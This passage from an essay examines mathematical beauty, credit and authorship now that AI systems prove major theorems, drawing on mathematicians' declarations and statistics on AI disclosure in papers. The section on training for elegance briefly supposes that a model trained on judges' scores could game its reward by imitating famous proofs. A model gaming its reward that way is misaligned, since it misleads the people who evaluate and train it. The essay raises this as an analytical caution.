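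The adjective study by Inglis and Aberdein gives him some support, because mathematicians who called a proof beautiful tended to call it enlightening too. But ratings of one word account for only about a third of the variation in ratings of the other, and we would expect a larger share if both words named the same quality. Some proofs are also beautiful without being enlightening. For example, many readers will enjoy the base-3 proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, but it gives them little idea of why the theorem holds.

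In 2008 the philosopher Cain Todd went further than Rota and argued that scientists' supposed aesthetic judgements may not be aesthetic at all. A physicist who calls a theory beautiful may really be reporting that it seems true or explains a lot. Breitenbach and Rizza think that such arguments extend easily to mathematics. They also describe Todd's later, less sceptical view, which draws on psychological research into feelings such as certainty and the sense of having understood. These feelings are fairly reliable signs of how well our thinking is going. When reasoning is easy to follow, for example, mathematicians tend to trust it. Todd now holds that such a feeling is also aesthetic when our thinking and its object seem to be in harmony, so a judgement of beauty can be partly about understanding and still be aesthetic.

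But a proof may seem easy only because it is familiar, and people in several of the experiments on beauty could have been responding to familiarity. The feeling Todd describes would then mislead them about how well they understand the mathematics.

In 2015, Angela Breitenbach drew on Immanuel Kant's philosophy to argue that mathematical beauty is a feeling we have in response to our own creative reasoning as it leads us to knowledge. This fits Poincaré's description of his discoveries. A reader who works through a proof can share the feeling by recreating some of the reasoning, but someone who only gets an answer from PYTHIAGORA can't. Breitenbach's account implies that the people in Zeki's experiment who liked equations without understanding them were enjoying something other than mathematical beauty.

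Rieger, who argued that some pure mathematics can be regarded as art, replies to the sceptics that we should take mathematicians at their word. When they call a proof beautiful, they needn't be secretly rating how useful or fruitful it is. Ordinary usage supports him, since a mathematician can call a proof enlightening but ugly without contradiction, just as Moshkovitz could find the Unique Games proof unnatural and still expect to learn a lot from it. Beauty and understanding often come together, but someone choosing between two proofs may have to decide which matters more.

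### How theorems came to stand in for understanding

Mathematicians mostly reward one another for theorems, which is odd if they want understanding. David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, blames the profession's code of honour in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026). He says that under the code's unwritten rules, definitions are "worth zero points", explaining other people's work counts against you, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. He quotes Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds".

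Bessis uses his own career to show how badly this measures the work. He ranks a result called Theorem 0.5 as his second best, although its proof takes only a few pages once the preliminaries are in place. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. He never submitted the paper to a journal. One of its definitions was later crucial to his solution of a classical problem in his field, and that solution permanently raised his standing. Bessis says that when he solved the problem he was "a social parasite" of the better mathematician he had been when he wrote the definitions. He also thinks he did harm by announcing another theorem on a conference slide, because nobody else then had a reason to write it up.

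The mathematician Benjamin Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work and human understanding its product. Theorems were convenient because committees can count them, but nobody has found a way to count or buy understanding. Thurston had already complained about this in 1994, comparing mathematics to soccer, where one or two players score but we judge the team as a whole.

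Counting theorems was a tolerable way to measure understanding while only people could prove them, because anyone who proved a hard theorem had almost certainly understood something new. A machine can now prove a theorem without any person understanding anything, which is also why the medallists call solved problems a proxy. Bessis fears for mathematics, which the public has always mistaken for the production of theorems. He thinks the human side of the work, which he calls "secret math", consists of intuition and mental techniques that never became part of the curriculum.

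Theorems are rewarded partly because other mathematicians can check them, not only because they are easy to count. A committee that rewarded understanding directly would have to rely on reputation or on how well a candidate talks. Jaffe and Quinn's insistence on the written record makes sense for the same reason. Bessis and Thurston were both established when they complained about credit, but a young researcher without a reputation may be safer with a system that counts theorems.

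### If machines explain better

Collas writes that "an oracle answers; a science explains," but machines have begun to explain too. Moshkovitz needed OpenAI's Astra to make sense of the Unique Games paper, and Rubinstein is writing his guide to the Riemann proof with three AI systems. A machine that knows every field well and has endless patience might become a better teacher than any mathematician. Collas accepts that nothing we know of prevents machines from proposing good definitions, though he thinks people would still have to recognise them as good.

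If all this happens, Thurston's argument will no longer show that mathematics needs human researchers. He measures success by whether people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly, and a machine that taught them well would do well by that measure. Anyone who defends the profession by appealing to understanding has to accept that understanding might one day be a reason to prefer the machine.

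People would still have to understand the mathematics themselves. Collas stresses that one person can't copy understanding from another but has to rebuild it. If a machine proves a theorem and writes a flawless explanation that nobody reads, human understanding does not increase. Some people will therefore have to spend years studying, whatever the machines can do, and others will have to fund them. This argument won't persuade someone who agrees with Nguyen that understanding is a luxury.

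It is unclear how much people would understand if they never searched for proofs. Todd's later view is a reason for caution, since a very clear lecture may give listeners the feeling of understanding without the ability that usually comes with it. Researchers could test this by setting a problem that the lecture didn't cover. After a lecture on Kempe's colour swap, for example, they could ask the audience to prove that five colours are enough for any map, and compare people who had only heard the lecture with people who had first struggled with the four colour problem. If the second group did much better, people would have to keep trying to prove things to understand them, even when a machine had already found the proof.

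Thurston also gave a social reason for doing mathematics. In a 2010 post quoted in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), he wrote that mathematics "only exists in a living community of mathematicians", and that its real satisfaction lies in learning from others and sharing with them. By his account, people left foliation theory partly because his papers were hard to learn from and partly because they wanted understanding and credit of their own, which a list of his theorems didn't give them. A machine that lectured well could have helped them understand the subject, but if it had also proved every theorem first, they would have had no credit to earn.

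## What each view implies for automating mathematics

Suppose machines learned to prove every theorem and to explain it well. People could then understand as much mathematics as they liked, but there would be no theorems left for them to prove. People who see mathematics as an art would mind this most. Their two main arguments against automation are that proving theorems is worth doing for its own sake and that a proof loses something if it has no human author. Unlike the argument that machines lack taste, these arguments don't get weaker as the machines improve.

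### The argument from activity

In a 2026 essay in Boston Review, a number theorist calls mathematical research a "free creative art", in Poincaré's phrase, and a rare surviving kind of unalienated labour. Karl Marx called labour alienated when workers don't control it and somebody else owns the product. The essay recounts how the mathematician Stefaan Vaes, when he received a Belgian science prize, told Queen Mathilde that mathematicians choose their profession "because we like it". Its example of alienated work is an offer from Handshake AI to pay mathematicians $185 to $400 an hour to help train an AI model. The firm that commissioned the work would own the results.

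Horgan (2023), in *Should Machines Replace Mathematicians?*, quotes Michael Harris, who sees mathematics as "a free, creative activity". Harris worries that tools such as Lean will encourage a "stunted vision" of it as a product rather than "a way of being human". The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Proving theorems is free creative work that people do for its own sake.
2. Such work is valuable to the person who does it, whatever it produces.
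3. A machine's proof supplies the product but not the work.
4. So if machines do the proving, people lose something that the machines' proofs can't replace.

*The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) gives some evidence for the first premise. Graduate students have to write good papers but mostly choose their own topics, and mathematicians get invited to speak about whatever they last proved, regardless of its importance. Weinreich compares mathematicians with athletes, whose job is to play well more than to win.

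Many mathematicians do want to win, though. In *Math, Beauty, and Ego*, an undergraduate's essay, A.T. (2026) describes grieving after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. The grief was puzzling because the theorems A.T. loved were as beautiful as before. A.T. concluded that mathematics had always been partly about pride in being good at something difficult. An older professor replied that the beauty would remain, but that "most of us would not be content with pure contemplation". A.T. came to think that wanting to take part is more than vanity. If so, the second premise holds even for competitive people, since they also value doing the work themselves.

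The conclusion gives people a reason to keep proving theorems. It doesn't by itself justify stopping machines from proving them, because people and machines could both do it. An opponent of automation also has to show that people can't or won't continue once machines have taken over.

### Golf, labyrinths and chess

When Halmos discussed amateurs who try to divide any angle into three equal parts, he mentioned a visitor from outer space who watches golf and wonders why nobody simply puts the ball in the hole. Dividing the angle is easy with a ruler that has two marks on it, but that breaks the Greek rules, just as placing the ball in the hole by hand breaks the rules of golf. The Greek rules allow only an unmarked ruler and compasses, and mathematicians have proved that no method within them works for every angle.

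The philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of a game offers an answer to the visitor. Suits (1967) argued in *What Is a Game?* that players aim at some result, such as a ball in a hole, but use only the means that the rules allow. The rules exclude easier means, and players accept this only because it makes the activity possible. He later shortened the definition to "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles" (quoted in Mitchell, *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*). One of his examples is a man in a labyrinth whose friend arrives overhead in a helicopter. The man accepts a lift if he only wants to be outside, but declines if he wants to find his own way out.

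Before 2026, a mathematician who wanted to know whether the Riemann hypothesis was true and one who wanted the experience of proving it would have done the same work, because thinking hard was the best method available. By Suits's definition, neither would have been playing a game. Now the one who wants the experience has to ignore the existing proof. If they do so only to keep the activity possible, proving the theorem has become a game, even though the work is the same.

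People also refuse AI for reasons that wouldn't make their work a game. A student may avoid it to learn, much as golfers keep their eye on the ball to improve their drive. Weinreich refuses partly because he thinks AI companies endanger everyone. Suits discusses a similar case, in which someone tries to save a friend from a murderer but won't kill the attacker. The rescuer isn't playing a game, because the reason for limiting the means is moral.

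Suits denied that games have to be trivial. He imagined a man called George who is so devoted to golf that he leaves his wife and six children destitute. George is still playing a game, but his wife may resent it more than if he had neglected her for good works. Taxpayers could feel the same about mathematicians. If proving theorems by hand is a game, the argument from activity is a good reason for anyone to do it, but a weaker reason for a government to pay for it. Golfers can earn a living from spectators and sponsors, but mathematics has hardly any audience.

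Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, offer a better reason for public support. They think taking part in intellectual life is good for people even if someone else could do the work more efficiently, and that each generation owes the next the chance to do so. Mathematicians learn their skills through something like an apprenticeship, and if the tradition died out, machines might not restore it. This supports paying for teachers and some practising mathematicians, but it doesn't establish how many a government should fund. Hadari and Koberda accept that today's journals and departments may not survive.

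Chess gives some evidence about whether people keep doing something after machines surpass them at it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, observe that chess is still popular. Players train with engines, use them to re-examine old theory and look for weaknesses in the engines. Leykekhman (2026), in *Lessons from Chess*, finds that human chess has in many respects flourished.

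*The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue about the future of the profession, recalls "centaur" chess tournaments, in which each team consisted of a person and a computer. Engines soon became so strong that a team tended to lose when the person overruled the computer. Since people generally couldn't improve on the engines' moves, they presumably kept playing because they enjoy it.

The Boston Review essay makes fun of an argument circulating among mathematicians that AI will solve mathematics because it solved Go and both are games. The conclusion doesn't follow, because what is true of one game need not be true of all. A more comforting argument is that mathematics will survive AI because it resembles chess, and chess survived its engines. This has the same flaw, since it depends on how closely mathematics resembles chess, and the two differ in an obvious way.

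### Whether open problems get used up

People can still play chess from the same starting position however many games engines have played, but a theorem can have only one first proof. Tao, quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), thinks people are mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". The Erdős problems website listed 652 open problems in August, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI's October release alone had more than half that many results, across all areas of mathematics.

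Tao also fears that researchers will stop sharing promising ideas, now that even a rumour can set off an enormous AI effort to reach the result first. That would damage what the Boston Review essay calls a gift economy, in which ideas count as mathematics only if people are free to share them.

András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, is less worried. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he writes that most solved problems have always led to deeper questions, and that this will now happen faster. He also says he has always thought twice before discussing unfinished work, because people sometimes took each other's ideas long before AI. Hadari and Koberda find it plausible that there are endlessly many interesting results to discover, though they note that this is somewhat controversial.

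Even an endless supply of problems might not help people, who need problems that interest them, that they can solve after some years of training, and that no machine has solved yet. In *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, Borretti (2026) expects machines to push the frontier so far that nobody could reach it in a lifetime of study. If machines also solved the easier problems along the way, the only unsolved problems left would be too hard for people.

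How much this matters depends on what a mathematician wants. *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* compares the change to mountain climbers becoming miners. Miners can exhaust a seam, but a mountain is still there after somebody has climbed it. Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral researcher in India, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026) that he can enjoy discovering an idea that is already known, but feels an additional happiness when it seems new. Machines threaten mainly that additional happiness. People can still rediscover a proof if they avoid reading it first, as students do with exercises, but research careers depend on new results.

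Some mathematicians therefore want to reserve certain problems for people. Juhász objects that nobody would accept this from cancer researchers who could find a cure with AI in a few weeks. If the reserved problems matter, the public loses by waiting, and if they don't, the public may ask why it pays anyone to solve them. He also compares the proposal to a coachman who argues against cars and says the real point of travel is to enjoy the scenery.

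The case for leaving work to people is weak when others need the result, but it can be right when people value the work itself, as they do with many open problems in pure mathematics. Nobody outside the subject is waiting for the answers to these problems. An unsolved problem can also be useful to a field. Weinreich notes that mathematicians valued the Riemann hypothesis partly because its difficulty motivated so much other research. Reserving a few problems for human mathematicians might therefore deprive the public of very little. The arrangement would be hard to enforce, however, because a single published AI proof would end it for everybody, whereas cheating at chess spoils only one game.

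### The argument from authorship

Enayat's essay draws on the German philosopher Walter Benjamin, who wrote in the 1930s about how photography and film were changing art. A painting exists in one place and has its own history. Benjamin called the resulting sense of uniqueness, distance and tradition its "aura", and thought that it withers when copies circulate.

A proof can have an aura even though, as Enayat acknowledges, it is supposed to make personal authority unnecessary. Anyone with the right training can reconstruct the argument for Euclid's lemma without relying on Euclid's wisdom. Yet mathematicians keep attaching people to their results, as in Hilbert space, Noether's theorem and Gödel numbering. These names link an idea to a style of thought, a school or a remembered person. The origins of an AI proof are scattered across mathematicians, models, formal libraries and institutions,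 so the proof can be valid and still have no history that anyone can follow.

This becomes an argument against automation if a proof's history is part of its value, because a machine's proof would then be worth less than an identical proof by a person. Hadari and Koberda consider this case by comparing two identical papers, one entirely AI-generated and one "AI-vegan", meaning that the author used no AI.

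Something close to this happened in the summer of 2026. Ronnie Cheng wrote a paper on matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics, and before releasing it he gave the same problem to an AI system called Danus. Weinreich reports that Danus found an equivalent proof without access to Cheng's.

A reader who wants the theorem or the method gets the same thing from either version. Hadari and Koberda conclude that the difference is in what the paper shows about its author. Until recently, a paper was evidence that somebody had thought hard about the subject and understood it. In September a journal asked one of the two for an opinion on a paper whose author had disclosed using AI. He found it unsettling because he couldn't tell how much of the work the author had done, not because he doubted that it was correct.

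The community could find other ways to get some of the information about people that it has lost here. Weinreich suggests replacing authorship with co-ownership. Anyone who showed as much understanding of a paper as we expect from an author could claim a share in it, even after publication. This would take a lot of time, since he estimates that explaining a whole paper to a suitably sceptical audience often amounts to a graduate course.

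Proof writing may change as portraiture did after photography. Photography destroyed most of the trade in miniature portraits because many customers just wanted a likeness and a photograph was cheaper. Painting survived, partly because people also cared how a particular painter saw the sitter. Similarly, machines might settle famous conjectures, for which almost any correct proof will do, while people keep writing new proofs of known theorems in their own styles. Authorship could also change instead of disappearing. Photographers became famous artists, and mathematicians already attach Alpöge's name, along with Claude's, to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

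A proof is less closely tied to its maker than a portrait is. Hadari and Koberda suggest that a performance by Louis Armstrong would lose something without the player's inner life, whereas the content of a proof may survive without a human source. Juhász doesn't see why the public should prefer a purely human solution to an AI-assisted one, but he allows that people may value it as a human achievement, like a handmade product. Readers who want human proofs would have to rely on labels to identify them, as buyers of handmade goods often do.

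The mathematician Vladimir Lazić takes a stricter view. "Mathematics is not mathematics unless done by humans," he writes in *Where I stand on AI*, and he thinks the same of literature and art. If this is a definition, nobody can refute it, but it doesn't settle much, because people who need a theorem will use a machine's proof whatever we call it.

### AI-free departments

Weinreich calls for total opposition to the use of AI in mathematics. He proposes that departments adopt anti-AI policies for student work, reserve some posts for mathematicians who don't use AI, and give more weight to AI-free papers in tenure decisions. He also wants more money for talks and seminars. This would help ensure that human mathematicians "at least persist as a minority".

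He also thinks that writing a proof creates the understanding a mathematician needs to take the ideas further, so reading a machine's proof is a poor substitute. He fears that people will become mere messengers, like a novice who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The novice will either win one game and lose the other or draw both, but nobody would admire the win.

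Barak replies on Windows on Theory that this position fits the view of mathematics as an art of human expression. He notes that Archimedes, Newton, Euler and Gauss were deeply interested in applications, and argues that anyone who cares about applications needs discoveries made with AI. He concludes that AI-free mathematics isn't viable as an academic field. Recreational and competitive mathematics can set their own rules, he says, but even chess players would be unwise to reject AI completely.

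This argument works against an entire profession without AI, but less well against a protected minority, because other mathematicians could supply the applications. Barak's other question, whether an AI-free paper could cite results that people obtained with AI, is harder to answer. If it could, it would depend on the work it was meant to avoid, and if it couldn't, its author would have to trace the origins of every theorem it used. In some cases, the author could assume a result instead of citing its AI proof. Number theorists already prove theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and an AI-free number theorist could continue to do so even if AI proved it.

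Departments would also struggle to enforce the rule, because writing a paper takes months and can't be supervised like a chess game that lasts a few hours. Hadari and Koberda doubt whether anyone can still be completely free of AI's influence.

### Artists who welcome AI and engineers who resist it

Juhász places pure mathematics on the border between science and art and favours AI, although Barak and Weinreich might suggest that artists oppose it and practical people welcome it. Enayat says that he is "more thrilled than scared", but he wants to keep some domains for human discovery and fears that market forces will take over pure mathematics. He also draws hope from Benjamin's observation that enlargement and slow motion reveal things the unaided eye can't see, and thinks that AI may show mathematicians structures and analogies in the same way.

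Engineers can also have good reasons to limit automation. Klowden and Tao borrow a distinction from computer security, where a blue team defends a system and a red team looks for its weaknesses. In their version, the blue team creates new material and the red team tests it. They consider AI relatively safe on the red team, but unsafe for any blue-team work that the red team can't check. By this rule, AI may prove a statement that people have already vetted, but it shouldn't build a new theory without human review, because Lean can't check whether the definitions are the right ones. An engineer might also reject a proof that nobody will be able to repair.

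| | Welcomes AI in mathematics | Resists or restricts it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons from art | Juhász, Enayat | Weinreich, Lazić, Harris |
| Reasons from engineering or use | Barak, Nguyen | DeMillo and Lipton; Klowden and Tao, for work that nobody can check |

The table classifies reasons more than people. Barak also thinks that pursuing science out of curiosity is good in itself, Tao uses AI in his own research, and Harris is ambivalent rather than opposed. But all four cells have somebody in them, so whether someone sees proof as art or engineering doesn't determine what they think of AI. Among those who see mathematics as an art, their view of AI depends more on whether they value beautiful results or the process of making them, while among those who see it as engineering, it depends on whether they think people can inspect what the machines produce.

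### The five stages

The two views differ more clearly on which stages of the work to hand over.

| Stage | Art view | Engineering view |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People choose | The users choose, and machines look for gaps in the library |
| Finding the idea | People, with as much help as they want | Machines, optimising for truth |
| Writing it down | Disputed | Machines, optimising for reusability |
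| Checking | Mostly machines, optimising for truth | Machines, except for statements and definitions |
| Explaining | People, or machines optimising for clarity | Machines, optimising for clarity to users |

Someone with the instrumental view would largely agree with the engineer, but would put effort into clarity and reusability only as far as users need them.

*Choosing the question.* In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), a guest post on Aaronson's blog, the theoretical computer scientist Mark Braverman urges mathematicians to ask what they want to happen to their subject, instead of asking what will happen to it as if they were spectators. Aaronson's introduction suggests that choosing what is interesting may be the last part of mathematics left to people. Borretti expects machines to take over that part too. He thinks they will have better taste than people, so a person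 who directs them will get worse results than one who just supplies a proof checker and pays for the computing.

Borretti may be right if "worse" means fewer or less useful theorems, which is what an engineer would measure. But people who choose a question because they want to understand the answer aren't trying to do well on that measure. A machine could advise them on what to study, but it can't surpass them in wanting to understand it.

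*The Dialectical Theorem* takes as an axiom that AI alone can solve any problem that a person and an AI can solve together. If this is true, the engineering view gives no reason to include a person in finding the idea for a proof. The art view still gives one, because it values a person doing the work even when that doesn't improve the result.

Mathematicians can also take some help from AI without reading a finished proof. They could ask only whether a lemma is true, or for a single hint, as a chess player might try a position alone before consulting the engine. Sadhukhan, who has used substantial AI assistance in a few of his papers, says the experience feels different. People who do mathematics for the experience may have to find out for themselves how much help spoils it.

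*Writing it down.* Halmos compared writing out a proof to a draughtsman's work, so he would presumably have been happy to let a machine do it. Weinreich would not, because he thinks people come to understand an argument by writing it. Hadari and Koberda also note that authors make discoveries and change definitions while they write. Both sides can be partly right, because some passages are routine, but authors discover while writing others that the idea doesn't work. They often can't tell which passages are routine until they have written them. Someone who sees proof writing as engineering would let machines write everything and judge the results by whether they fit the library and whether other proofs can use them.

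The case for automating proof checking is old. In 1998 Thomas Hales completed a proof that the usual way of stacking oranges is the densest way to pack equal spheres. The proof relied on a program of more than 100,000 lines. According to the Boston Review essay, the referees worked on it for years, then "became exhausted and quit". In 2003 Hales started a project to produce a formal proof, which his team finished in 2014. The essay also quotes John Harrison, an engineer at Intel, who asked how we can trust bridges and aircraft if we doubt the mathematics behind them.

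Few people would miss checking proofs. Tao has suggested that some of the prestige of proving theorems first should pass to people who verify and digest AI proofs, but Weinreich thinks checking large numbers of them sounds boring. Lazić is an exception and won't submit papers to journals that let machines referee them. Even someone who sees proof writing as engineering would keep people in charge of statements and definitions. Klowden and Tao warn that somebody could subtly alter a key definition in a shared library, and the proof checker would keep accepting proofs that no longer established the intended results.

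*Explaining.* Klowden and Tao expect mathematicians to pay more attention to what formal proofs omit, such as the reasons for choosing a strategy and the attempts that failed. These are harder to check automatically, and so harder to train machines on. Borretti thinks machines will be better teachers anyway, and that people won't want to read about frontier mathematics. If he is wrong about the audience, the art view leaves room for both machine and human explanations. A reader may want the clearest explanation to learn a subject and a particular mathematician's account for pleasure, much as people read both textbooks and memoirs.

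### Why elegance is a poor training target

Developers often improve AI systems through reinforcement learning, in which they score a system's attempts and adjust it to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely. Truth is a good target for this because a proof assistant can check a formal proof regardless of its style. Reusability is harder to score, but developers can count how many later proofs use a lemma. They can measure clarity by testing how well readers understand a proof.

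Klowden and Tao worry about "odorless" proofs, which pass every formal test but give readers little sense of why the argument works. They mention Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, whose solutions to problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad were correct but contained redundant or inexplicable steps. Someone who regards proofs as works of art might therefore want to train machines for elegance as well as correctness.

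The scores have to come from judges, who may disagree. Suppose a theorem has three correct proofs. Half of the judges give the first proof 10 out of 10 and the other half give it 2. The second proof gets the same scores from the opposite halves, and everybody gives the third 7. The averages are 6, 6 and 7, so training would push the system towards the third proof, which is nobody's favourite. Mathematicians' ratings of Kelly's proof were widely spread in just this way. A system trained on such averages would learn to avoid whatever some judges strongly dislike, including much of what others love.

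It could also earn high scores for the wrong reasons. A proof's reputation can raise its ratings, so a machine might learn to make its proofs sound like famous ones. Developers could avoid judges by rewarding short proofs, which are useful to anyone who maintains a library. But length would be a poor substitute for judgments of beauty, because the study of adjectives found little relation between beauty and simplicity.

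The evidence doesn't entirely rule out using taste. Paired choices seem to produce more agreement than scores, so developers could use them to break ties between correct proofs. It may be better for a system to produce several proofs and learn from the choices of the one person who will read them, since this doesn't require judges to agree. It would also avoid hiring mathematicians by the hour to rate elegance for a company, work much like what Handshake AI was offering.

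## What mathematicians say and do about AI

Some mathematicians who see proof as an art welcome AI and others resist it, and the same is true of people who see proof as engineering. The two groups could still differ on average. Few mathematicians write essays about AI, but thousands have signed declarations, hundreds have answered surveys, and a growing share disclose in their papers how they used it.

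### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025 about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met at Leiden University to discuss how machines were changing mathematical research. Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology then convened a group of sixteen, including Michael Harris. The group spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) and published it on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

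The drafters name five values and a threat to each. They also make many recommendations, some of which appear here beside the value they most directly concern.

| Value | Threat | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs give certainty and show why a result is true | Plausible arguments that are wrong and hard to tell from correct ones | Ask for human descriptions of the central arguments |
| Each result has authors who take credit and responsibility | Models that return people's ideas without citing them | Name only people as authors, and look for the sources of ideas |
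| Anyone can in principle check an argument without proprietary tools | Careers that depend on access to the companies' models | Disclose tools, and fund public computing |
| Mathematicians judge work by its depth, difficulty and significance | Announcements by press release, often without a paper | Keep publishing in peer-reviewed venues |
| Expert communities choose their own questions | Companies steering research towards problems that suit machines | Fund laboratories that are independent of industry |

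The list doesn't include beauty, and the drafters never call mathematics an art. They ask mathematicians to consider which AI tools to use, if any, and whether protecting these values might be worth a delay in getting results, but they don't ask for a ban on AI.

Signing the Leiden Declaration is poor evidence that someone opposes AI, because people with very different habits support it. *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, an article that Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications republished from Leiden University, names as supporters Peter Scholze, who avoids AI, and Kevin Buzzard and Jeremy Avigad, who have spent years formalising mathematics. Avigad thought the declaration would help people decide "how, when, and whether" to use the new technology. His August essay, *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026), is openly optimistic about AI.

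### The medallists' declaration

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medallists published a shorter and angrier text, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. One of them, Tao (2026), posted it on his blog and regretted that they had not had time to consult more widely.

The medallists argue that famous problems have served as landmarks because, until now, solving one required new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. AI companies can now announce a solution before anyone has written it up properly, isolated the new methods or cited earlier work. The medallists conclude that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that rushing to solve them could destroy that understanding.

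Thurston made many of the same points about human mathematicians in 1994. The medallists also argue that the companies' goals and the community's are "severely misaligned". But they accept that AI could speed up real understanding, and they make no specific demands of the companies. More than 7,200 people signed within five days.

### Two objections to the medallists

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but didn't sign the letter. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) begins with his attempt, at about eleven, to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He wrote down the cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125) and took the differences between neighbours, which are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next ones are all 6. He found that for *n*th powers, the differences eventually all equal *n* × (*n* − 1) × …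 × 1. This didn't prove Fermat's theorem, but it helped him understand difference sequences much better when he later studied them. He offered the story as support for the medallists' point that people learn from problems they fail to solve.

Gowers disagreed with the letter about the primary goal of mathematics. A quarter of a century earlier, he had described a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that, to those who mainly want to understand and see problems as the means. He thought it was good for mathematics to have people all along this spectrum, and feared that a large fraction of them, himself included, would take the letter to mean that their temperament was wrong.

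Gowers's spectrum between solving problems and seeking understanding is different from the distinction between art and engineering. A problem-solver may love a surprising trick for its own sake, as Hardy did, or may just want the answer. Someone who seeks understanding may want it for its beauty or because it will help others prove more theorems.

András Juhász's account of the profession in Proofs and Prompts supports Gowers. Juhász wrote that most mathematicians have valued solving problems highly, and that many saw theory building as a means to an end. Solving a famous hundred-year-old problem almost guaranteed publication in a top journal. According to Juhász, the view that problems are only proxies began to circulate once AI had overtaken people at solving some of them. The medallists could answer that Thurston held this view long before AI solved any such problems.

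M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, agreed that mathematics is about understanding, but pointed out in Proofs and Prompts that departments count papers and citations and that committees judge postdocs by their publication lists. He thought it strange to spend decades building institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. He also thought the charge of misalignment naive, because nobody should have expected large corporations to share mathematicians' aims.

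Doğan's argument identifies an omission by the medallists, who wrote that the profession would have to adapt "in several ways" but proposed no change to hiring, prizes or journals, where their influence is greatest. The argument doesn't refute them, because institutions can reward a proxy without mistaking it for the goal.

### How many papers disclose AI

Mathematicians' use of AI in their papers has moved much faster than their declarations about it. For *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) collected all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the main preprint server between 1 March and 20 August. They had a language model search each paper for statements about AI and quote the evidence. They found 3,575 papers whose authors disclosed using AI. In 1,712 of these, AI had contributed to the mathematics, most often by helping to construct a proof. A manual check of a sample was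 still under way when they published.

Abrishami (2026), in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, reported a similar rise for the research group Epoch AI. Hendrik De Bie of Ghent University did his count by hand. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, describes how he opened every new paper in classical analysis and representation theory for a week in September and wrote to the authors individually. By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*

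| Count | Period in 2026 | Any AI use | AI used for the mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | March | 4.75% | 1.39% |
| Jin and colleagues | 1–20 August | 24.14% | 14.09% |
| Abrishami | August | 25% | 6% |
| De Bie, two fields | 14–18 September | 40.1% | 34.9% |

The last column varies partly because the counts use different definitions of a contribution. For example, Jin and colleagues include formalising and checking, while Abrishami counted only papers that credit AI with a substantial research contribution.

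Some of the rise may come from people admitting to AI use they would once have kept quiet about, especially after the Leiden drafters called for disclosure in June. But a lot of AI use still goes undisclosed. In De Bie's sample, 85 of the 152 papers had no statement about AI, and only six included a statement that none was used. Some authors told him that they refused to name the model they had used. The publisher Springer has told at least one journal that it will require a statement with every new submission by the end of the year. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants all journals and conferences to require detailed statements.

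By Jin and colleagues' figures, AI contributed to the mathematics in 1.91% of papers in numerical analysis, 7.95% in number theory and 11.74% in combinatorics. The order is the same if we count every use of AI, including coding. These figures are a rough test of the engineering and instrumental views. If a practical attitude made people readier to use AI, we would expect numerical analysts, who design methods for computer calculation, to use it more than number theorists, but they use it less.

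This doesn't show that mathematicians who see proof as an art are keener on AI than those who see it as engineering. Models are good at combinatorics and number theory, and fields may differ in how openly people disclose using AI. Jin and colleagues say their data can't separate these explanations. But if ideas about proof do affect who uses AI, they seem to matter less than what the models are good at.

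### Whose name goes on the proof

The Leiden drafters want credit and responsibility to stay with people. But Quanta Magazine reported in November that OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as an author. The July paper on the Jacobian conjecture is by Alpöge and Claude Fable 5, and the August paper on zeros of the zeta function, the partial result related to the Riemann hypothesis, is by Claude alone.

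Readers have traditionally taken an author's name to show both who had the ideas and who will answer for mistakes. When a model finds the proof, these are no longer the same. Listing Claude as an author may more accurately show where the ideas came from, but a model can't be embarrassed by an error or be obliged to correct it. A company can at least withdraw a paper, as OpenAI did with three proofs in October. The Leiden rule keeps someone answerable, but it sometimes means naming people who had few of the ideas.

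If proof writing is an art, a false claim of authorship misleads readers about whose achievement they are admiring, but if it is engineering, it matters more who will repair the proof.

Qi Guo, a mathematician at Renmin University of China, proposes in *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026) that when committees assess a person's contribution to a paper, they subtract everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if the person did it by hand. They would give credit for choosing the problem, reformulating it, creating concepts and taking responsibility. This is nearly the opposite of Weinreich's proposal to favour AI-free papers. Under Guo's rule, a student who spent a month finding a proof that a model finds in an hour would get no credit for it, and the rule would become stricter as the models improved.

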